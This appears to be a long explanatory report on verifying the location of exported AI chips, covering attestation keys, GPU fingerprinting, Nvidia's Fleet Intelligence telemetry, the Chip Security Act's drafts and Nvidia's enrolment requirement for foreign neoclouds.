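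The key therefore matters more than the clocks or the map of landmarks. If a smuggler can copy the key, the theorem applies again and no improvement in timing will help. The smuggler would not need the accomplices, because a single relay holding the key could answer from the licensed building.

### How hard is the key to copy?

Attestation is part of what Nvidia calls confidential computing, a set of features that keep a tenant's data and code secret from the operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia designed these features to resist threats including software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connections between the GPU and the rest of the server. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

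That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a prying operator, but less reassuring against a smuggler, who owns the chip and can keep it in a laboratory for months. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that someone with physical access and specialised equipment could extract the keys. It does not report that anyone has done this to an Nvidia GPU.

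The cost of extracting a key would matter a great deal, because each GPU has its own key and a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip without breaking it. Based on Megaspeed's import figures, a chip costs at most about $34,000, and few smugglers would spend more than that to hide one. A software flaw that exposed the keys would be more dangerous than a laboratory attack, because the same method would work on every chip of that model.

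Outsiders can't easily judge how likely such a flaw is, because only one component of Nvidia's confidential computing system, the GPU's kernel module, is open source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the system from scattered documents and experiments, but offers only informed guesses about how some of the other components work. The researchers reported the security problems they found to Nvidia.

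The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, also takes key extraction seriously. In one design it describes, the operator can add its own random value when a device arrives, and the device derives a new identity key from this value and the factory secret. Someone who copied the factory secret during shipping then can't imitate the device. This protects an honest operator from thieves in the supply chain but would do little for BIS, because the operator is the party BIS wants to check.

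A third danger is that someone breaks the mathematics behind the signatures. In the worst case, a smuggler could then forge any chip's reply without touching the chip. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms, but they said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

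Nvidia's switch systems sign their attestations with ECDSA P-384, an older method that is not one of those standards. That alone doesn't mean the discovery affects it, so any effect on chip signatures is unknown. If chips needed a new signature method, replacing keys that Nvidia has fused into hardware could be harder than updating a web browser.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU without any stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and the right program can turn these into a fingerprint. The program would run on each GPU before sale, and the verifier would keep the results. Later, a trusted server would have the GPU run the program again, compare the new fingerprint with the old one, and measure how long the GPU took to respond.

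The program makes the GPU's many processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, race to update a shared counter. In each round, one thread on each block waits a short random time, then tries to read the counter and add one to it. The values the threads read show the order in which they reached the counter, which varies from chip to chip. The server also supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so a smuggler can't record one fingerprint and keep replaying it.

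Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the record made before sale and the other two as later checks, then matched each check to the most similar fingerprint on record. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they used the better match from a pair of runs.

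With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 100% figure extends down to 98.5%. An error rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 false alarms each time someone checked a million chips. More runs per check would presumably reduce the errors, but picking one chip out of a million is harder than picking one out of 24. Tee and Happel also list things they have yet to establish, including whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use.

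Timing looks like a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary might speed the program up, for example by overclocking the chip, and use the time saved to hide a signal's longer journey. A 1% speedup would save 29 milliseconds, and a signal takes only 20 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Singapore to Hainan and back.

Brands and Chaum moved slow signatures out of the timed step, but that won't work for the fingerprint. If the fingerprint could arrive later, a decoy in Singapore could answer the timed challenge while the real chip produced the fingerprint in Hainan.

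Registration would also be slow, because the server can use each seed only once. Daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, each GPU would spend nearly 12 hours on registration before sale. Chips already deployed have no such record.

The scheme also fails if a smuggler can simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. Tee and Happel expect that ruling this out would take several rounds of attack and repair, preferably with help from people who know the GPUs' internals. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that a smuggler who can beat all the known ones could still fail the next check. For now, any working system would have to rely on keys.

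### Would location checks make chips easier to attack?

Critics of the Chip Security Act worry less that smugglers will defeat the checks than that the checks might make everyone else less secure. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, makes this argument in the institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), where he says the checks would give attackers two new targets.

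One target for attackers is the chip's trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that holds the attestation keys and whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. Dalton argues that a network path into this environment would defeat its purpose by putting the confidentiality and integrity of customers' data at risk. The other target is the network of 39 to 500 landmark servers, which would connect to every chip they track. Attackers could flood these servers with traffic to take them offline, or manipulate network delays to distort the measurements.

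The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a broader case against the bill as introduced in 2025. It argued that manufacturers would put the same mechanism in chips for American and allied customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in it might learn the location of processors in military and critical-infrastructure systems. Older chips would also stay in use with their flaws unfixed. The Center objected to a section of the Senate bill as well, describing the result as "in effect" a kill switch. The section itself only told two departments to study the feasibility of modifying how illicitly acquired chips function.

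The main precedent for the security objection is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while still letting the government decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet (a trade association of technology companies) and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to request a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer. TechNet has separately warned that untested security mechanisms "may expand attack surfaces or degrade performance". An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to get in. Chinese authorities have also raised suspicions about backdoors in Nvidia's chips.

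Supporters reply that the necessary functions already exist. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a ping-based check could use the secure channels Nvidia uses for attestation, and would need only a software update. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* likewise expects companies to rely on remote attestation. Nvidia advertises attestation for anything "from a single GPU to a global fleet".

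The CAIS Action Fund also stresses that a location check does not require remote control of the chip. The landmark sends a query and the chip replies. A chip found in the wrong country would keep working, and the landmark would have no access to its data or computations. On this view, the Clipper chip is a poor comparison because it gave the government access to the content of communications.

### Which designs each argument fits

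The two sides are partly talking about different systems. R Street's summary of the CSET report describes three places to put the code that signs the chip's replies. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option. New hardware is the most secure, but can't cover chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware, the middle option.

The supporters' reply fits the software option best. A program on the server could call the GPU's existing attestation functions without changing anything inside the GPU, so R Street's concern about the trusted execution environment would hardly apply. But the CAIS Action Fund promises that the chip's owner would control this program, which is a serious weakness in a system for catching dishonest owners, even if it reassures honest ones about their security.

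A check that can withstand a dishonest owner probably needs new firmware. Signing is slow, so it has to be kept out of the timed step. To allow this, the chip must hold back its random bits until the timing ends, and standard attestation has no step for that. The update would add code to the part of the chip that customers rely on to protect their data. R Street is right that a mistake there could do serious damage, and outside researchers would struggle to find it because most of Nvidia's system is closed.

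Still, the risk depends on what the new code can do. Attestation already accepts a random number from outside and returns a signed answer. A location check could do much the same, with the server's CPU handling the network connection. If the firmware accepts only one short message in a fixed format, R Street's claim that it would defeat the purpose of the trusted execution environment seems too strong. The claim would be fair if landmarks could open a session with the protected part of the chip and send it instructions.

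The danger of an attack on the landmarks depends on what happens when a chip misses a check. If the operator only gets an email, disabling the landmarks for a day is a nuisance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy mentions a RAND proposal under which chips could do only a limited amount of processing before their users had to renew a licence. If renewal depended on a location check, the same attack could stop data centres from working, and the kill-switch objection would apply in full.

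Supporters answer that the Act rules such designs out. However, the clause that the CAIS Action Fund quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area), and does not forbid them. The critics also have some reason to suspect that location checks would lead to further controls, because IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators could remotely lock or slow down misplaced chips once chips had the necessary mechanisms.

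The worry about central records applies to every option, including physical inspections, because each needs a list of chips and their permitted locations. A thief who stole the list could learn where a country keeps its computing power without breaking into any chips. Recording only a pass or fail for each check would limit what the thief could learn. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the Act would let secure facilities use on-site audits instead of network checks. It also argues that chipmakers and operators already hold far more revealing data than a location record, such as the power draw and temperature of individual GPUs.

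## What fleet-monitoring software reports and what it reveals

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects data from working GPUs. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as a way for operators to keep their machines healthy, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install it so that BIS inspections can verify chips and their locations. A maintenance tool must therefore also provide evidence of location, although most of the data it sends is unrelated to location.

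### From the server to Nvidia's cloud

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each GPU server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the GPU's driver passes readings to Nvidia's management software, and the agent collects them from there. It adds readings from the rest of the server, such as the processor, memory and disks, and works out whether each component is healthy. It then sends everything over an encrypted connection to a service that Nvidia hosts. The operator logs in to a dashboard on Nvidia's website to see the results.

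According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent by default sends measurements every minute, an inventory of the machine every hour and an attestation once a day. Operators can set the measurement interval anywhere from one second to 24 hours. NVIDIA's *Settings* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can also change. With both defaults, NVIDIA's cloud holds about half a million readings of each metric for each GPU.

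### What the agent sends

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 descriptive items, which the agent sends once or when they change, and more than 50 measurements that it sends repeatedly. They fall into four groups:

- **Identity.** Each GPU has a serial number and a unique ID. The server has an ID that survives restarts, a hostname and serial numbers for its disks.
- **Network.** The agent reports the server's public and private IP addresses and the MAC address of each network interface, which is an identifier for the network hardware.
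- **Configuration.** This group covers the models of the GPU and CPU, the versions of the operating system, driver and firmware, the size of the disks and how full they are, and the time of the last restart.
- **Recurring measurements.** These include clock speeds, temperatures, power draw, memory in use, traffic between GPUs, error counts, and the share of time that each kind of arithmetic circuit is busy.

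Nothing on the list contains a customer's prompts, training data or model weights. But a few items are names that administrators choose, and these can reveal more than Nvidia asked for. The hostname "kl2-bank-train-07", for example, would reveal a server's city, type of customer and purpose.

The list is also incomplete. NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information* describes a record that an operator can download for a single machine. It includes the chassis serial number, an ID for the current boot and a location, none of which are on the list. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* mention that the service's error analysis reads raw messages from the operating system's kernel. On Linux, a message about a GPU error often names the program that was running.

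### How the service gets a location

The location in each machine's record consists of a city, region, country, latitude and longitude. Nvidia's documentation does not explain where these come from.

Before the service launched, an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). That sounds like a form of delay-based verification.

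The documentation suggests that the software uses an IP address lookup rather than round-trip times. The agent reports the public IP address, and address databases typically return a city with coordinates. The published data list contains no round-trip time, and none of the agent's settings refer to one. The closest feature, in version 1.5, measures delays as machine information travels to Nvidia. According to the release notes, it is for monitoring performance and troubleshooting.

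Even so, the missing field doesn't rule out timing. Nvidia's servers could time any connection they receive without extra code in the agent, and outsiders can read only the agent's code. The service could also combine both methods. The public record doesn't settle which method Nvidia uses, but an address lookup seems more likely for the current dashboard because it would account for all the published fields. Nvidia could still be using or developing an undocumented timed check. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (December 2026) noted that Nvidia had not specified how it would verify locations during audits.

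The method matters because a VPN or proxy can make an address lookup return the wrong location, but can't make a distant chip respond to a timed challenge sooner. The agent can be set to send its traffic through a proxy. Many data centres need this to get through a firewall, but a smuggler could use it to hide a server's real address.

Nvidia's sample record gives latitude and longitude to four decimal places, which corresponds to about 11 metres and is more precise than either method could achieve. The sample is evidently invented, since its coordinates are about 27 km from the centre of Baltimore, the city it names. An inspector should treat the number of decimal places as formatting, not as evidence of accuracy.

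The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* described as machines in similar locations, such as the same data centre, state or country. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the zone is an optional label that the operator enters when enrolling a server, so it is not a measurement either. The label is useful as a declaration that someone can check, but a dishonest operator can enter a false one.

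Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. This seems to conflict with the default settings, under which every enrolled server sends its public IP address to Nvidia's cloud. The claim may be true of customers who run the agent without enrolling, or it may mean that Nvidia's staff can't freely view the data stored in the cloud.

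### Safeguards and their cost

Several features protect an honest operator. The agent is read-only, so it can report on a GPU but cannot change its settings or shut it down. When NVIDIA announced the service, it said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent's code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a security team can check what data it sends. An offline mode writes the same data to local files, so the team can inspect a sample before enrolling any servers. Operators can turn off some or all of the recurring measurements, and they can unenrol a server at any time.

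Most of these features make the service weaker evidence against a dishonest operator, who could unenrol a server the day before shipping it to China. The operator could also edit the public code so the agent keeps reporting the serial numbers of GPUs that have left.

Attestation would catch false serial numbers, but according to NVIDIA, Fleet Intelligence offers it only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, which includes the H100 and H200, gets monitoring without attestation. This limit comes from the service, because Hopper GPUs can already attest for customers who use confidential computing. Since version 1.4, the service has also accepted older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, without attestation.

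The gap affects many of the chips that smugglers have moved. C4ADS found Asian trade records of $13.4 million in shipments of A100s, H100s and GPUs based on the AD102, an Ada Lovelace design. If those chips were enrolled today, an inspector could rely only on reports from software that their owner controls.

An operator can download the inventory with Nvidia's digital signature, as NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* explains. The signature would stop the operator from editing the file before giving it to BIS, but it cannot guarantee that the contents are true, because the serial numbers and addresses come from the operator's own machines.

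Nvidia has published less about who can access the data. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* describes how a customer's administrator can let another organisation see the data, usually so that a cloud provider can help a tenant. It does not cover which Nvidia employees can see the data, or when Nvidia would give it to a government. Nvidia also says the service will gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all its installations to help predict failures, but does not explain how it makes the signals anonymous or whether it deletes them when the customer's retention period ends.

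### What an observer could infer

Nvidia's stated reasons for collecting the measurements are a good guide to what they reveal. Nvidia says that activity in the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, is critical for analysing deep learning. Heavy use of double-precision arithmetic indicates scientific computing. Integer activity in the tensor cores helps to analyse quantised inference (running a finished model whose numbers have been rounded to save memory). The video encoder's activity shows streaming and video processing. Nvidia also suggests using the energy counter to find which tenants or workloads use the most power. An observer with these readings could tell an AI cluster from one running a weather model without a sophisticated attack.

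Training a model and everyday use of a finished one produce different patterns of GPU activity, and both are easy to see with one reading a minute. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs busy at a steady rate for weeks, constantly exchanging data. When the run pauses to save its progress or recover from a fault, activity drops on all of them at the same time. A chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' day. The hour of the daily peak suggests the users' time zone, but it would not distinguish customers in Singapore from those in Beijing, because the two cities keep the same time.

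Shared pauses also let an observer work out which machines belong to the same job, and from that, how big the job is. The observer can then estimate the total computation:

total operations ≈ number of GPUs × peak speed × share of time active × duration

An H100 can perform about 10^15 half-precision operations a second. If 10,000 of them run together for 30 days with their tensor cores active 40% of the time, the estimated total is roughly 10^25 operations. The true figure would be lower, because a tensor core can count as active without running at full speed. But the estimate would be close enough to distinguish a frontier training run from a university project, and a competitor could use it to work out approximately how much the run cost.

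This calculation doesn't need frequent readings. At one a minute, each GPU sends 43,200 readings in 30 days, and errors in individual readings largely cancel out. The energy counter is even more robust because it records all the energy the GPU has used since its driver last loaded. If an operator cut reporting to once a day, the counter would still show each day's total, though not the hourly pattern.

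The size of the model is harder to infer. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so the memory in use on a group of GPUs puts an upper limit on the size of the model running there. That limit is often well above the model's actual size, because software that serves models usually reserves most of the GPU's memory in advance, and training spreads extra copies and intermediate results across the cluster.

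Some inferences need much more frequent readings. Each training step has a pattern of calculation and communication that might help identify the type of model. If a step lasts ten seconds, an observer needs a reading at least every five seconds to follow it. The default setting would combine six such steps into one reading. But the agent can report every second, so this protection could disappear if a verifier asked for more detail. Even then, patterns within a step, such as those of a model's individual layers, would stay hidden because they last only milliseconds.

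An observer could not plausibly recover the model from these readings. Sixty measurements a minute at four bytes each come to about 350 kB per GPU per day, while the weights in the example above take up 140 GB, and most of the 350 kB repeats what the observer already knows. Prompts and training data are safe for similar reasons.

These conclusions are based on what the counters measure and how AI workloads usually behave. Nvidia's documentation includes no test of how often someone could correctly identify a job from the readings, and the success rate would depend on the cluster. Jobs would be easy to identify on a cluster that one company rents for a single training run. On servers shared by many small tenants, the totals would still be accurate, but individual jobs would be hard to tell apart. A tenant could also disguise a job by running pointless calculations alongside it, but would have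 to pay for them.

The tenant may not know about the monitoring, because the operator can install the agent on the server without the tenant's involvement. The operator has a commercial worry of its own, because Nvidia sells the chips and could use the data when negotiating prices. A dashboard of how busy the chips are would show Nvidia which neoclouds are about to need more and which have thousands standing idle.

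### What a location check needs from all this

Fleet Intelligence sends dozens of measurements every minute that a timed check of which country a chip is in would not need, because they have no bearing on location. Its published list of measurements omits round-trip time, the one measurement that would make a location hard to fake.

Some of the extra data could help an inspector spot dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case. A real GPU draws power and gets warm, so a serial number with no activity behind it would look suspicious. This could help against a careless smuggler, particularly for Hopper chips, which the service can't attest. But anyone able to fake a serial number in software could also replay a real GPU's power readings.

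An operator can already switch off the recurring measurements and leave the inventory and attestation running. That would remove nearly everything an observer could use to study the work the chips are doing, and would barely weaken a location check. The agent would still send network addresses and hostnames with the rest of the machine's description.

The table compares what the service collects with what a location check needs. "Useful" means the item could help an investigator, but a well-designed check could do without it.

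| Data | For location | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPU serial number and unique ID | Needed | Identifies the chip; one permanent identifier would be enough |
| Attestation result | Needed | Proves that the reply came from that chip; not available for Hopper or older chips |
| Time of last report | Needed | Reveals chips that have gone silent |
| Round-trip time | Needed | Limits the distance; not on the published list, and the verifier could discard it after a pass or fail |
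| Country | Needed | Answers the question that most export rules ask |
| City and coordinates | Useful | Matter only if a licence names a particular site |
| Compute zone | Useful | Gives a declared location to check |
| Public IP address | Useful | Can raise suspicion, but a VPN can change it |
| GPU model | Useful | Shows which export rules apply; a chip registry would already hold it |
| Machine ID and chassis serial number | Useful | Can show that a GPU has moved to another server |
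| Firmware version | Useful | Helps to explain a failed attestation |
| Hostname, private IP and MAC addresses | Unneeded | Map the operator's internal network |
| Operating system and other software versions | Unneeded | Help with maintenance, and would help an attacker |
| CPU, memory and disk details | Unneeded | Describe the server around the GPU |
| Clock speeds, temperatures and errors | Unneeded | Describe the GPU's health |
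| Power and energy | Unneeded | Reveal how much work the GPU does and when |
| GPU memory in use | Unneeded | Hints at the size of a model |
| Utilisation and type of arithmetic | Unneeded | Reveals the kind of work and its approximate total |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unneeded | Helps to show which GPUs share a job |

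## What the law and Nvidia require, and who receives the data

An operator can switch off most of what Fleet Intelligence reports, or leave the service altogether. Two sets of rules may soon limit that choice. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of location check a condition of exporting AI chips. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make its software compulsory for many foreign customers. The bill and Nvidia's announcement both leave a lot unsettled about who may see the results and how they may use them.

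### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the official record, lists four sponsors from each party. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would require every covered chip to have a location-verification mechanism before export. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to bring the rule in.

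Later drafts loosened this. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House already counted on-site audits as a security mechanism. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* had extended the deadline to a year by August. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

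The bill then moved into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 28 June, Huizenga proposed new wording for the House version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-July the Senate's version was also expected to include the Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to agree to the combined package. Eastland reports that the Act changed little in the negotiations.

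As of 5 December, the negotiators did not appear to have published the final text, and Congress had not voted on it. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. Such lobbying usually happens during negotiations between the two chambers, and the Chip Security Act has survived them, so it will probably become law. The June amendment is the most recent full text available to the public, but the agreed text may differ.

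The table compares three versions. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or any other country that the Commerce Secretary adds.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism to check whether chips have gone illegally to a destination of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
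| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Required on credible information of a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Required when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Optional, with the same trigger |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that the longer deadlines could leave chips without basic checks until December 2027, and assumes that the semiconductor industry lobbied for them. The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner.

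### What counts as a check

The June amendment covers chips and computers that fall under certain export classifications and are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary CPUs and network switches. It also leaves out any chip inside the United States, so an American data centre would have no new duties for the chips it runs there.

For everything else, Commerce can choose from a menu:

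- **On-site audits.** Someone periodically counts the chips at the site approved for them.
- **Company statements.** A company confirms that it can account for all its chips. It must be an American company, a subsidiary of one, or another company that Commerce considers reliable. American companies must certify that they keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", but they are ordinary written assurances and involve no signature from the chip.
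- **Ping checks** from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Anything else** that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

Under the Act's June wording, Commerce could rely on audits and company statements alone, without sending any pings. People often describe the Act as a tracking mandate, which was fair in May 2025. Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company might sign a statement for its data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor nearby has to answer pings.

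Money probably limits how far Commerce can rely on audits. In its estimate of the committee version, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office projects that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no extra inspectors, so exporters, operators or firms that they hire would have to do any frequent audits.

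Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knows when an inspector is coming can arrange what the inspector will find, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with dummy servers. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection doesn't require it. Commerce could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits in its rule.

If Commerce chooses pings, it must use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The amendment also can't be read as requiring a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. These limits rule out waiting for a new generation of chips but allow the firmware update that CSET recommends.

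The requirement may be weaker than it looks, because Commerce would largely decide how strict its own duty is. It must recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days, and the requirement then applies only as far as it is consistent with those recommendations. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The report to Congress may propose looser export rules for chips with the mechanisms, which would give foreign buyers a reason to accept them.

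### When a company must report

The 2025 bill dealt with whether a chip was at the location and with the user named in the licence application. The June amendment deals only with whether the chip has illegally reached a destination of concern. Determining that takes much less data, since a pass or fail from a timed check would be enough.

The trigger for a report, however, has become broader. In 2025 a licence holder had to have credible information that something was wrong. Since March 2026 the trigger has been a check that fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once the company has had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A chip that stops responding because of a firewall or a failed update could therefore trigger a report. If a million chips were subject to checks and one in a thousand remained unresponsive past the repair period, BIS would receive 1,000 reports,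 most of them probably about honest operators.

The CAIS Action Fund says companies would notify the authorities only on credible evidence, which fits the 2025 wording better than the later versions. A stricter reporting requirement does have an advantage, because a smuggler's easiest move is to disconnect the chip, and under the 2025 wording an exporter who only lost contact with a chip might not have had to report it.

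The June amendment makes the reporting duty optional. Commerce "may" include one in its final rule, whereas the committee version required it. Without this duty, a company could run every check the law requires, find a thousand chips missing and have no obligation under the new rule to tell BIS. The amendment also leaves open who would report, and directs Commerce to ask the public which categories of people the duty should cover and how they should share information securely.

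All three versions let Commerce build a registry of every covered chip's location and current end-user, so BIS would not have to wait for reports. Rehman notes that the registry is optional in the committee version and wants it to be compulsory. In 2025 Commerce could demand the information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. Huizenga's June wording extends this to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer of an exported chip. The Congressional Budget Office expects these companies to have the information readily available, so complying should cost them little.

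The Act would require little information from each chip, but it would also allow the government to keep a detailed list of all of them. For an operator worried about disclosure, the list is a greater risk than the location pings.

The amendment does not define "end-user". In export law the term normally means whoever receives and ultimately uses the goods. For a rented GPU, that would usually be the operator. If Commerce read the term to include people who rent the chips, the registry would list the customers of every foreign cloud company that uses American chips.

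### Stronger mechanisms, kill switches and confidentiality

Commerce would have to study improvements to the first set of mechanisms within two years and report every year for three years after that. It could take up to two years after the study to require the improvements. If the president signs the Act in December 2026, the first improvements might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

Two subjects that the 2025 bill listed for study worried critics: "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June amendment lists neither. It keeps a general clause that lets Commerce study any other method of preventing unauthorised use or access, so Commerce could still study either subject without a new law.

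The amendment also contains the clause on kill switches and geofences that supporters cite, but that clause bans neither. The same list of clauses preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers, so if existing export law already lets Commerce demand a geofence, the Act would not take that power away.

The amendment's protections for the data are weaker. Commerce must "prioritize" reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity, but this duty applies only to the later improvements. For the first mechanisms, the amendment requires only consultation with privacy and security experts, among others, and rules that follow best practice. It doesn't list the permitted data, limit how long the data can be kept or ban its use for other purposes.

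It does incorporate two sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the chip controls. Section 1761(h) keeps licensing and investigation records from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. This would protect an operator from a competitor's request for the records, but it doesn't stop agencies from sharing them within the government. Section 1762 exempts export control decisions from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies, so an operator who thought BIS was collecting too much would have few ways to challenge it.

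### Foster's proposal for licensed chips

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Act's original sponsors, plans a bill that would go further. It would require a chip to check that it has a valid licence before it runs.

Such a design would eventually disable chips that a location check misses because they are offline. If the chip needs a fresh licence every month, a smuggler who disconnects it gets at most a month of use. The drawback, as with the RAND proposal for renewable licences, is that the issuer could also shut down legitimate data centres, either deliberately or through an outage.

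A licence renewal has to identify the chip, or at least prove that the chip is entitled to a licence, but it doesn't have to reveal anything about the chip's work. If the issuer required a location check at each renewal, it would also get a regular record of where the chip had been. Foster would need separate legislation in any case, because the Act's clause on kill switches excludes mechanisms that stop an unlicensed chip from running.

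Foster says Nvidia has called tracking feasible. Eastland recalls that an industry group that includes Nvidia had publicly said that tracking chips was untested and possibly technically infeasible. Both could be true, since a chip is much easier to locate when its owner wants it found than when its owner is hiding it. Nvidia can clearly locate chips when owners cooperate, because it now presents that cooperation to Washington as a safeguard against smuggling.

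### Nvidia's requirement

Nvidia introduced the requirement in two steps. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Companies that didn't seek partner status could still decline to enrol.

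On 30 November it extended the rule to neoclouds anywhere outside the United States. Nvidia's release states the whole requirement in one sentence, describing Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also says it will continue its own visits to customers' sites after delivery.

Many practical questions remain open:

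- **Start date.** TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has given no timetable.
- **Covered chips.** The requirement names no models and does not distinguish new purchases from chips already installed. For Hopper chips, the software can't provide attestation.
- **Refusal.** Nvidia has disclosed no penalty or enforcement procedure, according to TechRadar. Its obvious lever is to stop selling to the customer, which works less well on a company that already has the chips it wants.
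- **Settings.** Nvidia has not specified whether an operator can still turn off the recurring measurements, or how often a chip must report.
- **Sharing outside audits.** The release mentions BIS audits, but it doesn't rule out giving data to BIS at other times, or to other agencies.

The wording suggests that the customer would show its records to BIS during an audit, which would be a modest disclosure. But BIS could presumably ask Nvidia for the records directly, because Nvidia is an American company and keeps them in its cloud. Under the Act's registry power, BIS could also demand information about where the chips are and who uses them.

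The rule also misses many chip smugglers because it applies to neoclouds. A shell company that resells hardware has no reason to install monitoring software and no cloud business to lose. The rule would matter more in a case like Megaspeed's, where the suspicion concerns a real cloud company with a large fleet. But Nvidia says the software so far covers over 100,000 GPUs worldwide, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported.

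It is also unclear whether Fleet Intelligence would satisfy the Act. If it locates chips by looking up their network addresses, it is not a ping check, and it would qualify only if Commerce accepted it under the last option listed. A VPN can fool an address lookup, so the lookup probably would not give "significant confidence". Nvidia could fix most of this problem for newer chips by adding timed challenges from landmark servers.

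### Questions about tenants

A third rule, Commerce's rule on remote access, covers who uses the chips and took effect on 19 November 2026. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them. Eastland describes the rule more narrowly, as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies off clusters large enough to train advanced models.

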